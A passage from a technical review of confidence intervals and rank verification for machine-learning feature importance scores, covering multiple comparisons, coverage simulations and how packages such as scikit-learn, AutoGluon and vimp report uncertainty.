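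Two estimates can differ significantly although their confidence intervals overlap, even when the estimates are independent. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the test for a difference has a p-value of 0.03. Nicholls (2016) showed scientists a chart of a similar case in informal polls, and a large majority wrongly concluded that the two results were statistically equivalent (*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*).

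Nicholls gives two rules that hold for any correlation. If two intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the same level. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, the difference is not significant. In all other cases, significance depends on the correlation. The same issue arises with the ranges that Zhu and colleagues compute for tree-based SHAP values. They point out that one should compare two features under the same added training rows, but their experiments use the simpler requirement that the ranges do not overlap, which can make a stable order look uncertain.

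### Multiple comparisons

The rules for two intervals apply to a pair of features the analyst chose in advance. Twenty features form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally important and the analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, she would find 9.5 false differences on average. With independent scores and equal standard errors, the chance of at least one false difference is about 92%.

One solution is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of getting at least one false positive. With a Bonferroni correction for 190 tests, a difference must exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's procedure limits the error rate to the same level and can find more differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 5%.

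A more lenient solution is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the significant ones. If 100 of the 190 pairs test as different, a 5% false discovery rate allows about five of those results to be false. A geneticist who can follow up on dozens of genes may accept that. This approach is less suitable for a complete ranking, because a single false comparison can move a feature out of its true place.

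### An interval for each rank

Neuhof and Benjamini limit the chance of any false comparison and convert the results into intervals for the ranks:

1. For each test row, record one value per feature, such as its absolute SHAP value or its loss difference. The average of these values is the feature's score.
2. For each pair of features, subtract the two values in every row, and run a paired t-test in each direction.
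3. Adjust the p-values with Holm's procedure, or with a bootstrap procedure called Min-P that takes the dependence between the tests into account.
4. Count each feature's significant wins and losses. If rank 1 is the most important of $p$ features, the interval runs from 1 + losses to $p$ − wins.

The table shows results for one sample of 50 rows from the bicycle data, at a 90% confidence level. Rank 1 is the top rank here, whereas Neuhof and Benjamini number ranks from the bottom.

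| Feature | Score | Wins | Losses | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The probability that all seven intervals contain their true ranks is at least 90%. The true ranks are those the same fitted model would give on unlimited test rows. The guarantee holds because a rank can lie outside its interval only if at least one win or loss is false. Al Mohamad and colleagues proved this counting rule in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018). If features are tied, they share a range of ranks, and each of their intervals must contain the whole range.

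The intervals also give a set of candidates for the top three, which are the features whose intervals include rank 3 or better. Here the candidates are hour, year, temperature and working day. This set contains the true top three with at least 90% probability.

Neuhof and Benjamini found that the middle 90% of a feature's ranks across many bootstrap samples does not reliably contain its true rank. For example, if ten features are equally important, each one's interval should run from 1 to 10, but a feature that happened to score highest in the original data will stay near the top in most resamples, so its interval will be too narrow.

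### Simulations and rare large values

Neuhof and Benjamini tested their 90% intervals on 100 data sets in each of 486 settings, with 10 to 50 features, 100 to 1,000 rows and normally distributed importance values. The intervals contained all the true ranks in almost 100% of the data sets. The result was similar for SHAP values from random forests and boosted trees on simulated data. Neuhof and Benjamini acknowledge that the intervals are therefore wider than necessary.

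Coverage was much lower in one further simulation. The outcome was a sum of squares and products of 30 correlated features, so a few rows had extremely large SHAP values. With 100 rows, all the ranks were inside their intervals in 8% of the data sets with Holm's procedure and 63% with Min-P. With 3,000 rows, these figures fell to 1% and 14%.

Rare rows can explain why coverage fell with more data. Suppose that feature A has a SHAP value of about 1 in every row, while feature B has about 0.9 except in one row in 10,000, where it has 2,000. B is more important, with a mean of 1.1. But 74% of samples of 3,000 rows contain no such row, and in those samples A is clearly ahead. With 100 rows, ordinary variation between rows might still hide this false difference. Coverage would recover only when samples are large enough that most include some of the rare rows.

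Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. However, robust tests usually compare medians or trimmed means, so the ranking would be based on a different quantity, as with the median version of LOCO.

### Verifying only the top ranks

Checking whether the top feature is really the most important doesn't require comparing all 190 pairs. In *Gaussian Rank Verification*, Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025) compare the top feature with each of the others and keep the largest p-value. This needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because the top rank is verified only if every comparison is significant.

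The test needs to account for the analyst choosing the winner after seeing the scores. If two features are equally important, a one-sided 5% test of whichever scored higher would reject 10% of the time. When all the standard errors are equal, the corrected test is the ordinary two-sided test between the top two features, so a lead of 1.96 standard errors of the difference is enough at the 5% level, however many features there are.

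Testing the top feature against only the runner-up can fail badly when standard errors are unequal. Suppose three independent scores are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.38, with standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. The top feature leads the runner-up by 3.5 standard errors of the difference, but the third score is so uncertain that its feature could well be the most important. The full test gives a p-value of 0.24. Goldwasser and colleagues construct an example with five scores in which a 5% test against the runner-up verifies the wrong winner at least 34% of the time.

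An analyst can extend the test to further ranks by verifying the first rank, then the second, and so on, stopping at the first rank that fails. She can also test whether the top $K$ features are the right set, regardless of their order.

All of this assumes that the scores are independent, which is rarely true for scores from the same test rows. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) removes this assumption. It verifies the top $K$ features if each one scores significantly higher than every feature outside the group in a two-sided test that accounts for correlation. In the earlier example, the paired test would verify the order of temperature and humidity. Sood also gives a lower limit for the gap between the top group and the rest, which helps show whether the gap is large enough to matter. The scores must still be approximately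 normal, and the analyst has to estimate their covariance.

### Verified rankings for SHAP and LIME

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) applies the test for independent scores to explanations of single predictions. SHAP software usually samples subsets of features, so two runs for the same person and model can give different rankings. Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five data sets, chose 30 inputs from each, and ran two SHAP algorithms 50 times on every input. They treated the most common result over the 50 runs as correct and counted a run as an error if the test verified a different ranking or a different top five.

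| Permitted error rate | Highest error rate on any input |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 12% |

With only 50 runs, each error rate is a rough estimate. But if the true rate had been 5% on every input, the highest of 30 estimates would almost certainly have been above 4%. The test is therefore conservative on most inputs, probably because exact ties, where errors are most likely, are rare.

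The test often verified few ranks. On the German Credit data, which have 20 features, it failed to verify even the top feature at the 5% level for more than 25% of the inputs. The median number of verified ranks was one, and it rose to two when Goldwasser and Hooker allowed a 20% error rate. Neuhof and Benjamini's method with Holm's procedure tended to verify fewer ranks. Each run already used about 2,100 sampled subsets, the default in the shap package.

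More sampling can settle these rankings, but repeating the test until it succeeds raises the chance of error. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm discards the samples for a pair of features after a failed test and draws a new batch. Each test is then valid by itself, but for two tied features tested at the 10% level, the chance of a false result after two attempts is 19%. In the experiments, the highest error rates at the 10% and 20% levels were exactly 10% and 20%. However, Goldwasser and Hooker included only inputs on which the algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of the runs, which leaves out most near-ties.

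They also tested LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs at random points nearby. The version they used selects features one at a time and draws new points for each, so they divided the permitted error rate by the number of features. The highest error rate was 6% at the 10% level and 8% at the 20% level. On two of the five data sets, the procedure could not verify a top-five ranking often enough to measure its error rate.

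### Training noise in rankings

What a verified rank means depends on which noise the values in the test contain.

| Values that the test compares | Noise it covers | Training noise |
|---|---|---|
| One per test row | Test-set noise | No |
| One per shuffle of the same rows | Shuffling noise | No |
| One per sampled subset or random point, for one prediction | Sampling noise | No |
| One per retrained model | Variation between retrained models | In part |

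For permutation importance, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend computing one importance value per test row, because the choice of test rows added far more noise than the shuffling in their simulations. Even a ranking with little uncertainty from the test set can change when someone retrains the model.

They also show how to use retrained models. On records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, they trained random forests on 3,000 records each and computed permutation importances for every forest on the same 600 test rows. With ten forests, several ranks remained uncertain. But the data set has only 6,172 records, so if the training sets are random draws from the records outside the test set, any two share about 1,600 records. The paired t-test does not account for this overlap, so the rank intervals can be too narrow for the same reason as uncorrected intervals for refits. The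 rank intervals also leave out test-set noise, because every forest is evaluated on the same 600 rows.

Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, criticise the verification tests for assuming normal and independent scores. Their method, RAMPART, trains models on many minipatches, ranks the features in each, averages the ranks, drops the lower half of the features and repeats. They prove that it finds the correct top features with high probability if there are enough minipatches. A central condition is that any two features in the same minipatch are ranked in the right order more often than not. But all the minipatches come from one data set, so they share its errors, as refits do, and drawing more of them does not correct a wrong order caused by those errors.

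## How coverage is tested, and what the tests leave out

An interval that has been proven to work in large samples may still fail for a particular random forest trained on 1,000 rows. To check, a researcher has to compute the interval many times in a setting where she knows the true importance score, and count how often the interval contains it. Several choices in such a study can make an interval look better or worse than it is.

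### The steps of a coverage study

1. Choose a data generating process: a distribution for the features, a function that turns them into an outcome, and noise.
2. Fix the target, for example the population importance of $X_1$ under squared error.
3. Compute the true value of the target.
4. Draw a data set of $n$ rows, run the whole procedure on it, including any tuning, and store the interval.
5. Repeat step 4 with $R$ fresh data sets.
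6. Report the share of the $R$ intervals that contain the true value.

The target determines how much work step 3 takes. For model importance, each data set gives a different model with a different true value, so the researcher has to repeat step 3 for every data set. For learner importance, she first has to train the learner on thousands of fresh data sets. Molnar and colleagues used 10,000. For population importance, she knows the best predictor because she wrote the function herself, but LOCO also needs the best predictor without the feature, which has a simple formula only in simple cases.

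Coverage alone can't rank methods, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity has 100% coverage. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of intervals for the accuracy of medical image models, therefore recommends preferring narrower intervals only among methods with adequate coverage. For rank intervals, Neuhof and Benjamini similarly measure width, dividing the total width of all the intervals by the largest possible total, so 0 means that every rank is exact and 1 means that the data give no information about the order. The seven intervals in their bicycle example score 0.10.

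### An approximate true value

Researchers often have to estimate the true value, and the error in this estimate lowers the measured coverage. Suppose that an interval comes from $n$ rows, that the researcher estimates the true value from $N$ fresh rows for each data set, and that both have the same spread. A perfect 95% interval then has a measured coverage of

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+n/N}}\right)-1,$$

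where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Rows for the true value, per row in the interval | Measured coverage of a perfect 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 94.9% |
| 20 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 83.4% |

To lose less than half a percentage point, the researcher needs about 23 times as many rows for the true value as for the interval. In the simulations of LOCO-AdaMP, Cheng and Zheng used 10,000 rows for the true value and up to 2,000 for the interval, a ratio of only 5. They corrected for this by adding the variance of the estimated true value to the variance in the interval:

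$$\bar\Delta_j\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_j^2}{n}+\frac{\tilde\sigma_j^2}{N}},$$

where $\tilde\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the loss differences in the fresh rows. If their theory is right, this wider interval contains the estimated true value 90% of the time, which is the level they chose. Cheng and Zheng stress that it is only a device for checking the theory. A user would have no reason to widen an interval for an error that only the simulation contains.

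When a researcher computes the true value once and compares every interval with it, the error in that value is the same in every comparison, so drawing more data sets does not average it out.

### Averages over features

In an invented example, only two of a data set's 20 features matter. The intervals contain the true importance 60% of the time for those two features and 99% of the time for the other 18. The average coverage is 95.1%, so researchers who looked only at the average would recommend the method, even though its intervals often miss the true importance of the two features that matter.

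*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) reports that, with binary outcomes, intervals for a forest's predictions had too little coverage at one end of the range of test points and too much at the other. These errors cancelled out, so average coverage stayed at the nominal level. Gnasso avoids this problem by reporting coverage for each feature separately. When two of the five features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73% and 68%, while coverage for the three independent features stayed near 95%. An average over all five would have been about 85%, which understates coverage for the independent features and overstates it for the correlated ones.

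High coverage for each feature also doesn't mean that all the intervals in a chart are likely to be right. If 20 independent intervals each have 95% coverage, all of them are right in only about 36% of data sets. Neuhof and Benjamini count a data set as a success only if every true rank lies inside its interval, so a given coverage level is much harder to reach under their definition than under the usual one.

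### Too few data sets

Measured coverage is a proportion, so its standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/R}$, where $c$ is the true coverage and $R$ is the number of data sets. At 95% coverage, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points with 80 data sets, 1.5 with 200, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000.

A study that uses few data sets can miss failures that would matter to users. If 93 of 100 intervals contain the true value, that result is almost as likely for a method with 90% coverage (9%) as for one with 95% coverage (11%). A study with 100 data sets can therefore detect 60% coverage but can hardly distinguish 90% from 95%.

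Coverage measured on a limited number of data sets has some error, and it helps if researchers show that error next to the result. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) does this with a vertical bar around each measured coverage. When a study has dozens of settings, some low values can also be expected by chance.

### Whether an interval is off-centre or too narrow

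Undercoverage can arise because the intervals are off-centre, because they are too narrow, or both. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) separates the two causes with a formula. Let $b$ be the bias of the estimate, divided by the standard deviation of the estimates over repeated data sets. Let $\lambda$ be the average estimated standard error divided by the same standard deviation, so $\lambda=1$ means that the standard errors have the right size. If the estimates are normal, the coverage of a 95% interval is approximately

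$$\Phi(1.96\lambda-b)-\Phi(-1.96\lambda-b).$$

In that study of regressions on outcomes filled in by a model, one set of intervals had coverage of 91.8% to 93.4% over 1,000 data sets. The formula reproduced every result to within 0.4 percentage points. Setting $b$ to zero barely changed coverage, whereas setting $\lambda$ to one raised it to 94.6–95.0%. The intervals were therefore centred correctly but slightly too narrow.

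The distinction matters because more training data or a better learner reduces bias, while a better variance estimate corrects the width. The formula uses only the bias, the spread of the scores and the average standard error, which any coverage study can report. Williamson and colleagues report similar figures for population importance. They multiply the bias by $\sqrt n$ because it has to shrink faster than the standard error for coverage to reach 95%. In their comparison, intervals based on influence functions and bootstrap intervals had similar coverage and width, though the bootstrap intervals were slightly narrower in the smaller samples.

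### Forests in the simulation by Zhao and Williamson

Zhao and Williamson tested two intervals against two targets. The first interval, LOCO-MP, is for a minipatch ensemble. The second, which they call VIMP, is Williamson and colleagues' interval for population importance. For VIMP, they scored the two models on separate halves of the data.

The simulation used 200 data sets, each with 1,000 rows and 60 independent normal features. The probability of the binary outcome was a logistic function of $2X_1-2X_2$, so the other 58 features had no effect. The score was the rise in squared error when a method removed $X_1$, and its population value was 0.0710. LOCO-MP used 500 minipatches, each with 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. The learners were logistic regression (the correct form), linear regression (an incorrect form) and random forests. For LOCO-MP, the "strong" forest had 200 trees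 and a minimum leaf size of 20, the "middle" one had 100 trees and a leaf size of 100, and the "weak" one had 50 trees and a leaf size of 300. VIMP used a forest with default settings.

For each learner, Zhao and Williamson also computed a reference value for the importance of $X_1$ to a fitted model of that kind. The last two columns show how often the 95% intervals contained the population value and how often they contained this reference value.

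| Method | Learner | Mean score | Mean standard error | Coverage, population | Coverage, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO-MP | Logistic | 0.069 | 0.0054 | 92% | 91.5% |
| LOCO-MP | Linear | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 58.5% | 86.5% |
| LOCO-MP | Strong forest | 0.054 | 0.0039 | 8% | 11% |
| LOCO-MP | Middle forest | 0.050 | 0.0037 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| LOCO-MP | Weak forest | 0.036 | 0.0030 | 0% | 0% |
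| VIMP | Logistic | 0.072 | 0.0114 | 88% | 87.5% |
| VIMP | Linear | 0.062 | 0.0241 | 90% | 91% |
| VIMP | Forest | 0.059 | 0.0069 | 57.5% | 68.5% |

Only the logistic model gave scores close to the population value, and even its coverage was below 95%. With forests, LOCO-MP intervals almost never contained the population value, and VIMP intervals contained it little more than half the time.

The formula for bias and width also applies to these results, because the spread of the scores can be calculated from the bias and mean squared error that Zhao and Williamson report. For the strong forest, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0059 over the 200 data sets, but the average standard error was only 0.0039. The next table compares the reported coverage with the formula's prediction and shows what the formula predicts if only one of the two faults is removed.

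| Method and learner | Reported | Predicted | With correct standard errors | With no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO-MP, logistic | 92% | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| LOCO-MP, linear | 58.5% | 62% | 77% | 88% |
| LOCO-MP, strong forest | 8% | 6% | 18% | 81% |
| VIMP, logistic | 88% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| VIMP, linear | 90% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| VIMP, forest | 57.5% | 58% | 72% | 89% |

The intervals for forests fail mainly because of bias. Correct standard errors would raise the strong forest's coverage only from 8% to 18%. VIMP with the logistic model has almost no bias, and its coverage is too low entirely because its standard errors are about a quarter too small. The probable cause is training noise. The theory treats this noise as negligible, but a regression on 60 features fitted to a few hundred rows still varies noticeably from sample to sample.

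Under Zhao and Williamson's formula for the LOCO gap, a score is too low when the full model is farther from its best possible predictor than the reduced model is from its own. For the strong forest, the shortfall is 0.017, about a quarter of the true importance. The full forest has to learn a steep surface in two features, while the reduced forest learns a gentler curve in $X_2$ alone. Large leaves average over steep changes, so the full forest probably loses more accuracy. The score falls further in the other two forests as the minimum leaf size rises from 20 to 100 and then 300, which fits this explanation. A tree in the weak forest stops splitting at about 300 of its 800 rows, so it has only a few leaves to fit the surface.

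Paillard and colleagues argue that flexible learners are unlikely to meet the $n^{-1/4}$ condition behind the intervals for population importance. According to the results they cite, the error of large neural networks with $d$ features shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and forests behave similarly. With 60 features, halving the error would take more than $2^{62}$ times as many rows. Only two features matter in Zhao and Williamson's simulation, so the forests there may learn much faster than this worst case, but with 1,000 rows they were still too far from the best predictor.

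For the linear model, LOCO-MP's intervals covered the reference value 86.5% of the time and the population value 58.5% of the time, as one would expect from a method that describes a fitted model. For the forests, coverage of both values was low. This low coverage does not refute LOCO-MP's guarantee, because Zhao and Williamson used one fixed reference value per learner instead of the importance to each of the 200 ensembles, and they call the resulting coverage descriptive. The reference value may also measure something other than importance to the ensemble. LOCO-MP's score should be centred close to the importance of the ensemble it scores, but the strong forests had a mean score of 0.054 and a reference value of 0.069. A fair test of LOCO-MP would compute the true value separately for every ensemble, as Cheng and Zheng did.

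A further simulation by Zhao and Williamson used 500 data sets of 2,000 rows, with 800 features in 14 overlapping groups. Groups 1, 2 and 3 contained all the useful features, and both LOCO-MP and VIMP put the intervals for these groups above zero in every data set. For the other 11 groups, this happened in at most 0.2% of data sets with LOCO-MP and 1.6% with VIMP. These figures show that both methods find the right groups, but not whether the intervals contain the true values.

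LOCO-MP gave each of the three groups a mean importance score of 0.080, while VIMP gave them 0.052 to 0.054. The scores differ because the groups share features. To score group 1, LOCO-MP uses only the minipatches that contain none of group 1's features, which excludes every minipatch with group 2 or 3. The LOCO-MP score is therefore in effect the importance of all three groups together. VIMP removes only the features of group 1 and keeps those that groups 2 and 3 share with each other. An interval for one of these quantities would rarely contain the other.

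### Who has tested which interval

The table lists simulations that measured the coverage of intervals for importance scores or ranks.

| Interval | Tested by | Target | Learners | Rows | Data sets per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance with refits | Molnar and colleagues | Learner | Linear model, tree, forest | 100 and 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Conditional predictive impact | Watson and Wright | Model | Linear or logistic model, support vector machine, forest, neural network | 1,000 | 10,000 |
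| Forest importance, delete-d jackknife | Ishwaran and Lu | Learner | Forest | 250 | 250 |
| The same, with missing data | Föge and Pauly | Learner | Forest | 100 to 500 | 1,000 |
| LOCO-AdaMP | Cheng and Zheng | Model | Ridge, tree, kernel ridge | 200 to 2,000 | 100 |
| LOCO-MP and VIMP | Zhao and Williamson | Population and fitted reference | Logistic and linear model, forest | 1,000 | 200 |
| VIMP | Williamson and colleagues | Population | Regression, additive model, forest, Super Learner | 100 to 4,000 | 1,000 |
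| LOCO with a minimum width | Verdinelli and Wasserman | Population | Linear and additive models, forest | 10,000 | 100 |
| Conditional importance, targeted learning | Wang and colleagues | Population | Additive model, forest, support vector machine | 1,500 | 80 |
| Conditional Shapley importance | Gnasso | Known function | None fitted | 500 to 2,000 | 60 to 100 |
| Feature ranks | Neuhof and Benjamini | Model | Forest, boosted trees | 100 to 3,000 | 100 |

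Williamson and Feng (2020) also tested their SPVIM intervals in simulations in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*. Coverage rose to 95% as the sample grew, and the bias of the scores became negligible relative to their variance. They took the negligible bias as a sign that their condition on the learners' accuracy may only need to hold approximately.

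The table has no row for the plain t-interval around one model's permutation importance, for the intervals around SAGE and mean absolute SHAP, or for the corrected LOCO interval that Burk and colleagues offer in xplainfi.

Independent simulations of coverage are scarce. In nearly every row of the table, the people who tested the interval also proposed it. Föge and Pauly come closest to an outside test, since they applied an existing interval to incomplete data, though they also proposed a new version. Zhao and Williamson compared two existing methods, but Williamson is the lead author of one of them. Wang and colleagues describe the whole literature on the uncertainty of variable importance as scarce, which is hard to maintain for simulations in general, since the table has eleven rows.

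Independent testing matters because researchers naturally choose settings that suit their theory. Williamson and colleagues found that coverage with a forest rose to 95% as the sample grew when the outcome depended smoothly on the only two features. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation, which added 58 useless features and used squared error instead of classification accuracy, the same kind of interval had 57.5% coverage with a forest. Both results are valid, but an analyst with 60 features who knew only the first would have been far too confident in the intervals.

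Independent work on importance scores often leaves out intervals. Ableidinger's (2025) master's thesis, *Permutation Feature Importance for Correlated Variables*, simulated two predictors and an outcome, systematically varying all the correlations among them. The scores reflected the underlying correlations accurately when the predictors were uncorrelated, but with correlated predictors they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no clear relation to the strength of the correlation. Ableidinger concludes that analysts should not use permutation importance on correlated predictors. The thesis measures bias in the scores, not the coverage of intervals, but an interval around a score with a large enough bias would undercover even if its width were estimated well.

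The table has further gaps:

- **Tuned models.** Wang and colleagues used default settings for all their learners and explain that they did not tune them to increase coverage. Verdinelli and Wasserman also ran forests with default settings, and Zhao and Williamson fixed theirs in advance. Most analysts tune their models, which could reduce bias but makes the training procedure more variable.
- **Neural networks.** Of the studies in the table, only the one by Watson and Wright includes a neural network.
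- **Language models.** None of the studies covers scores for the words in a language model's prompt. The definitions assume a table in which each feature has its own column and the rows are independent draws. A word in a prompt has no such column, so a researcher would have to define the target before she could test whether an interval contains it.

### Coverage on real data

Wang and colleagues tested only on simulated data because, they say, real data sets cannot be used to verify whether intervals are calibrated. This is true for population importance, the quantity they estimate, because nobody knows the best possible predictor for a real population.

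For model and learner importance, coverage can also be tested on real data. A researcher with a very large data set can treat it as the population, draw many small data sets from it, and use the remaining rows to compute the true value. Nadeau and Bengio did this for prediction error with their 20,000 images of letters. For model importance, the researcher would train a model on each small data set and score it on the remaining rows, and for learner importance, average the scores of thousands of such models. No study in the table uses this approach, although it would preserve the correlations, outliers and odd distributions that simulations usually lack.

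Such checks on real data have found that confidence intervals for prediction error can have much lower coverage than intended. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) computed 95% intervals from the standard errors of ordinary cross-validation on 1,833 benchmark data sets, using logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Their average coverage was 55%. Replacing the multiple from the normal distribution with the larger one from the t-distribution raised it to 70.4%. Bootstrap intervals for decision trees had 22.4% coverage. Another of the study's six interval types had about 87% coverage for both logistic regression and decision trees.

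### The benchmark for prediction error

Intervals for importance scores lack the kind of comparison that exists for prediction error. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested 13 existing methods on 19 regression and classification problems, with seven learners and eight loss functions. They describe the comparison as neutral because they proposed no method of their own. They measured coverage, width and running time, and recommended a small group of methods. For the Nadeau-Bengio correction, they advise 25 refits with 90% of the rows for training, and Burk and colleagues pass this advice on to users of importance scores.

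Before this benchmark, the evidence on prediction error was much like that in the table above. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe three earlier comparisons. Nadeau and Bengio compared seven methods on one real and two simulated problems, with two learners each. Bayle and colleagues used two data sets and a single target that the competing methods were not designed to cover. Bates and colleagues considered only linear models.

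The benchmark's treatment of targets would also suit importance scores. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues distinguish the error of one model trained on the available data, which corresponds to model importance, from the average error of models trained on fresh data sets of the same size, which corresponds to learner importance. They found that researchers often propose an interval without saying which target it is for, so they measured every method's coverage of both. When a method had been proved to cover a related quantity, such as the error of models trained on fewer rows, they measured its coverage of that quantity too.

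The choice between the two targets hardly matters if a learner's error approaches its limit faster than $1/\sqrt n$, because the difference between them is then negligible relative to the width of the interval. Random forests with many features usually do not learn that fast, and the difference can be substantial. The choice probably matters at least as often for importance scores, since two forests with nearly the same error can rely on different features.

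The benchmark excludes AUC, because it has no loss for single rows, and time series, because their rows are not independent. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also did not repeat each experiment with different random splits, arguing that the effect of the splits becomes negligible as their number grows.

### Why comparable studies are rare

Computing time is one reason the tests are limited. Molnar and colleagues tested twelve combinations of process, learner and sample size, each with 10,000 data sets and 15 refits per data set. That makes 1.8 million trained models for each way of resampling, which would take three weeks on one processor at a second per model, or 34 years with neural networks that take ten minutes each. LOCO takes even longer because every refit also needs a model without each feature. With Zhao and Williamson's 60 features, that is 61 models instead of one.

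Minipatch ensembles avoid this multiplication, but they need many small models. Cheng and Zheng trained 18,000 for each data set, so 100 data sets in each of 72 settings require about 130 million models. In their benchmark for prediction error, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues applied three of their seven learners only to the methods that had done best with the other four, because running all the combinations would have exceeded their computing budget. An equally broad benchmark for importance would have to repeat the work for each definition of importance and give results for each feature, because averages across features can be misleading.

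Researchers also tend to choose easy problems because they need to know the true importance to check coverage. Many studies use a linear function of normally distributed features, for which population importance is simple to calculate. Wang and colleagues generate the outcome as $5X+\varepsilon$, Gnasso uses $2x_1+x_2+x_3$, and half of the settings in Molnar and colleagues' study come from $x_1-x_2+\varepsilon$. Learners approximate such functions well, so the model bias that ruined the forest intervals in Zhao and Williamson's simulation is less likely to appear.

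A compromise is to keep the features of a real data set, fit a flexible model to the real outcomes, and generate new outcomes from that model's predictions plus noise. The best predictor is then known, and the features keep their real correlations. For each feature, the researcher must still approximate the best predictor that doesn't use it, for example by training on millions of generated rows. The result also depends on which model generated the outcomes, since a forest will learn more easily from data that another forest produced.

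## Reporting intervals to users

Most people who rely on importance scores never read a coverage study. They see the table or chart that a software package produces, often with a range beside each score, and can judge what the range means only from its label.

### What six packages print

In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *sklearn.inspection.permutation_importance* returns the mean and standard deviation of each feature's score over repeated shuffles. The user guide's chapter *Permutation feature importance* trains a linear model on diabetes data, shuffles each column 30 times and prints "0.204 +/- 0.050" for the top feature. The 0.050 describes how much the score varies from one shuffle to the next. The standard error of the mean is only 0.050/√30 ≈ 0.009, and neither number measures how much the score would change on another test set. The guide links the spread to "the specific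 trained model" and does not call it a confidence interval. But its example prints only features whose mean exceeds two of these standard deviations, so anyone who copies the code uses a selection rule with an unknown error rate.

AutoGluon is a program that trains and combines many models automatically. By default, its *TabularPredictor.feature_importance* method adds a 99% confidence interval for the "true underlying importance value". The interval's sample size is the number of shuffles, which is five unless the user changes it or sets a time limit. With fewer than 5,000 test rows, every shuffle uses all of them, so the interval accounts only for variation between shuffles. In the earlier example with 400 test rows, the score varied by 0.01 between shuffles and by 0.04 between test sets. In that example, a 99% interval of this kind would contain the model importance about 39% of the time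 with five shuffles, 20% with ten and 5% with a hundred.

AutoGluon also prints a p-value and describes 0.01 as a 1% chance that the feature is useless or harmful. A p-value is not that probability, and this one also leaves out test-set noise. If a model makes slight use of a feature that is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features, the feature's model importance is exactly zero. But on any given test set, its average importance over endless shuffles is about equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below zero. With enough shuffles, nearly half of such features would therefore get a p-value close to zero.

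The Python package fippy computes its intervals from the variance between repeats, which its PyPI page (version 0.2.0) attributes to Monte Carlo noise. Burk and colleagues instead describe the intervals as based on the losses of the test rows. If the method changed between versions, a user who upgrades could get a much narrower interval under the same name.

The package sage also prints confidence intervals, which show how far the computation has converged. PyPI's *SAGE* page lists a notebook that compares these intervals with the spread across runs. This is a useful check of the computation, but runs on the same model and rows cannot measure test-set noise.

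*R/vimp* (Williamson, Feng and Wolock) names population importance as the target of the vimp package and calls the package's intervals asymptotically valid, meaning that coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of rows grows. *Introduction to vimp* (Williamson, 2025) shortens this to "valid inference on the true importance". The example in *R/vimp* has only 100 rows. Its outcome follows the same formula for which Verdinelli and Wasserman found 0% coverage with random forests and 10,000 rows. The example combines a forest with three other learners, and this combination may do much better, but a user would have to know the literature to see why the choice of learners matters.

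By default, the xplainfi package prints only the importance score. Users can request an uncorrected interval, which mlr-org calls invalid for inference, or the Nadeau-Bengio interval, which it says has better "but still imperfect" coverage. The package warns users who combine conditional predictive impact with cross-validation that the method was validated with a single test set.

| Package | Label | What varies | Target | Coverage evidence cited |
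|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Standard deviation | Shuffles | The fitted model | None |
| AutoGluon | 99% confidence interval | Shuffles | "True" importance | None |
| fippy | Confidence interval | Repeats with new replacement values | Not stated | None |
| sage | Confidence interval | Sampled rows and feature orders | Not stated | Notebook on spread across runs |
| vimp | Confidence interval | Rows, through the influence function | Population importance | Its methods papers |
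| xplainfi | None by default, several on request | Refits or test rows | Model, learner or population | Published simulations for some methods |

### Twenty intervals and a decision

Suppose a chart shows 20 features with 95% intervals. If coverage is 95%, one interval misses its target on average. At 60% coverage, which is about what the corrected interval had for linear models in Molnar and colleagues' simulations, eight miss on average, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

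The misses matter most when someone takes an interval above zero as evidence that a feature is important. Suppose that 15 of the 20 features are useless and that the intervals miss equally often on either side. On average, about 0.4 useless features would have an interval entirely above zero at 95% coverage, compared with three at 60% coverage. A doctor might then present those three to patients as risk factors.

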